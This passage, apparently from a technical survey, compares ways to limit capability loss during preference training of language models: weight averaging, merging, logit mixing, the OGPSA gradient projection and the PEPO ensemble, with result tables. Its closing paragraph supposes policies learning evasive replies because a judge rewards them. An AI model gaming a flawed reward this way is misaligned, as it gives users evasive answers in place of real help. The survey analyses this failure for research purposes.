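| With HMA | 9.3% | 38.9 | 66.6 | 37.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.2 | 66.3 | 38.1 |
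| With HMA | 11.5% | 42.5 | 66.4 | 38.7 |

Averaging did not measurably lower the win-rate here. The small increases could be sampling error, since one standard error for 805 prompts is about one point at these win-rates. The gains on language tests are also modest, and we cannot tell what share of the original loss they recovered without the starting models' scores.

Lin and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.2$, which they found reduced capability loss without lowering the reward. Under their formula, this would keep only a fifth of the change from preference training. Preserving the whole reward with so small a fraction would be surprising, so 0.2 may be the weight on the starting model instead. Testing several values between 0 and 1 avoids the ambiguity.

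#### Other ways of mixing models

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that averaging an instruction-tuned model with its original pretrained model can restore calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) while keeping or improving accuracy. Because averaging moves the model back towards one without instruction tuning, a developer should also check that the averaged model still follows instructions.

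Merging several trained policies is riskier. When Kim and Lee merged four DPO-trained adapters, Qwen2.5-7B lost nearly all its wins on Arena-Hard until a final round of training repaired it. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also recommends testing safety separately, because a merged model's safety may vary with its capability.

A developer can also mix the two models' outputs instead of their weights. Lee and colleagues use an approximation in which $f_\theta$ and $f_{\text{ref}}$ are the scores that the policy and the reference policy give to each possible next token:

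$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda} \approx \mathrm{softmax}\big(\lambda f_\theta + (1-\lambda)f_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Setting $\lambda = 0.5$ approximates a policy trained with twice the original β, so a developer can preview a stronger constraint before starting another run. The approximation assumes that the first run reached the optimum for its β, and it requires running both models for every token.

### Removing harmful directions from each update

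Averaging shrinks useful and harmful changes together. Gradient projection tries to remove only the changes that would damage selected skills. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, introduced a method called OGPSA that does this in three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on a small sample of data for each skill to preserve.
2. Turn those gradients into a set of perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix $U$.
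3. Remove the part of each safety-training gradient $g$ that lies along those vectors:

$$\tilde g = g - UU^{\mathsf T}g$$

Suppose a model has two weights, the safety gradient is $(3, 4)$, and the gradient for a general skill points along $(1, 0)$. The projected gradient is $(0, 4)$. A small step along it leaves the skill's loss unchanged to first order, but reduces the safety loss by only 64% as much as a step along the original gradient at the same learning rate. Protecting the skill can therefore slow preference learning.

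Sun and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples. Every five steps, they recomputed the gradients for helpfulness and truthfulness, using about 200 examples for each. The table averages their scores over four safety tests and six other tests, including MMLU and IFEval, and gives each change from the starting model in points.

| Method | Llama, safety | Llama, other tests | Qwen, safety | Qwen, other tests |
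|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +10.3 | −9.0 | +16.9 | −1.7 |
| DPO, then weight averaging | +7.5 | −0.9 | +7.5 | −0.8 |
| DPO with LoRA | +8.8 | −2.8 | +18.2 | −2.1 |
| DPO with general data mixed in | −6.2 | +0.7 | +5.2 | −0.9 |
| DPO with gradient projection | +11.1 | −0.1 | +23.2 | −0.5 |

Averaging removed most of Llama's capability loss and kept about three-quarters of its safety gain. For Qwen, it removed about half the loss but also more than half the gain. Mixing in 10,000 UltraFeedback examples lost even more safety. LoRA was unreliable: it helped Llama after DPO alone, but when supervised safety training came first, Llama's IFEval score fell to 16.8%, compared with 43.3% without LoRA.

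Gradient projection had the best average safety gain for both models and the smallest capability loss for Qwen. But it lowered Llama's score on StrongREJECT, a test of harmful requests, from 97.7% with ordinary DPO to 85.9%. These trade-offs are all measured in safety points, so they do not show how much projection would reduce the win-rate under a general preference judge. The table includes only one averaging ratio per model, and another might have done better.

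The method protects mainly the skills in its reference data. Qwen initially scored 3.3% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. After training, it scored 1.9% when the reference data contained only helpfulness examples and 3.2% when the examples concerned truthfulness. The gradients also become outdated as the weights change. Computing them only once lowered the score to 1.5%, about the same as with ordinary DPO. In supervised training, projection increased the running time from 109 to 176 minutes, while mixing in general data increased it to 245 minutes.

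### Combining several policies

Ensembles address the risk that one policy exploits an error in its own training data. Barla and colleagues divide the preference pairs into separate subsets and train a small adapter on each. Their method, PEPO, then favors responses that all the resulting policies consider likely. Apart from a correction for each prompt, its unnormalized score for a response is the lowest probability that any policy gives it:

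$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y\mid x) \propto \min_{\ell}\,\pi_\ell(y\mid x)$$

If three policies give a response probabilities of 20%, 18% and 1%, its score is 1% before normalization. A single policy that gives a strange response a high probability therefore has little effect.

Barla and colleagues report that PEPO outperformed DPO on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and on Yi-34B, so it did not lose preference quality in those comparisons. Generation takes more compute with PEPO because several policies have to evaluate the text, and exact sampling takes longer when the policies disagree.

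PEPO's theoretical guarantee covers the reward that people's preferences reflect, not benchmark accuracy. Training the policies on separate subsets also wouldn't help much if the judge makes the same error throughout the data. If the judge always prefers evasive replies, every policy can learn to evade, and the ensemble will agree on the wrong response.
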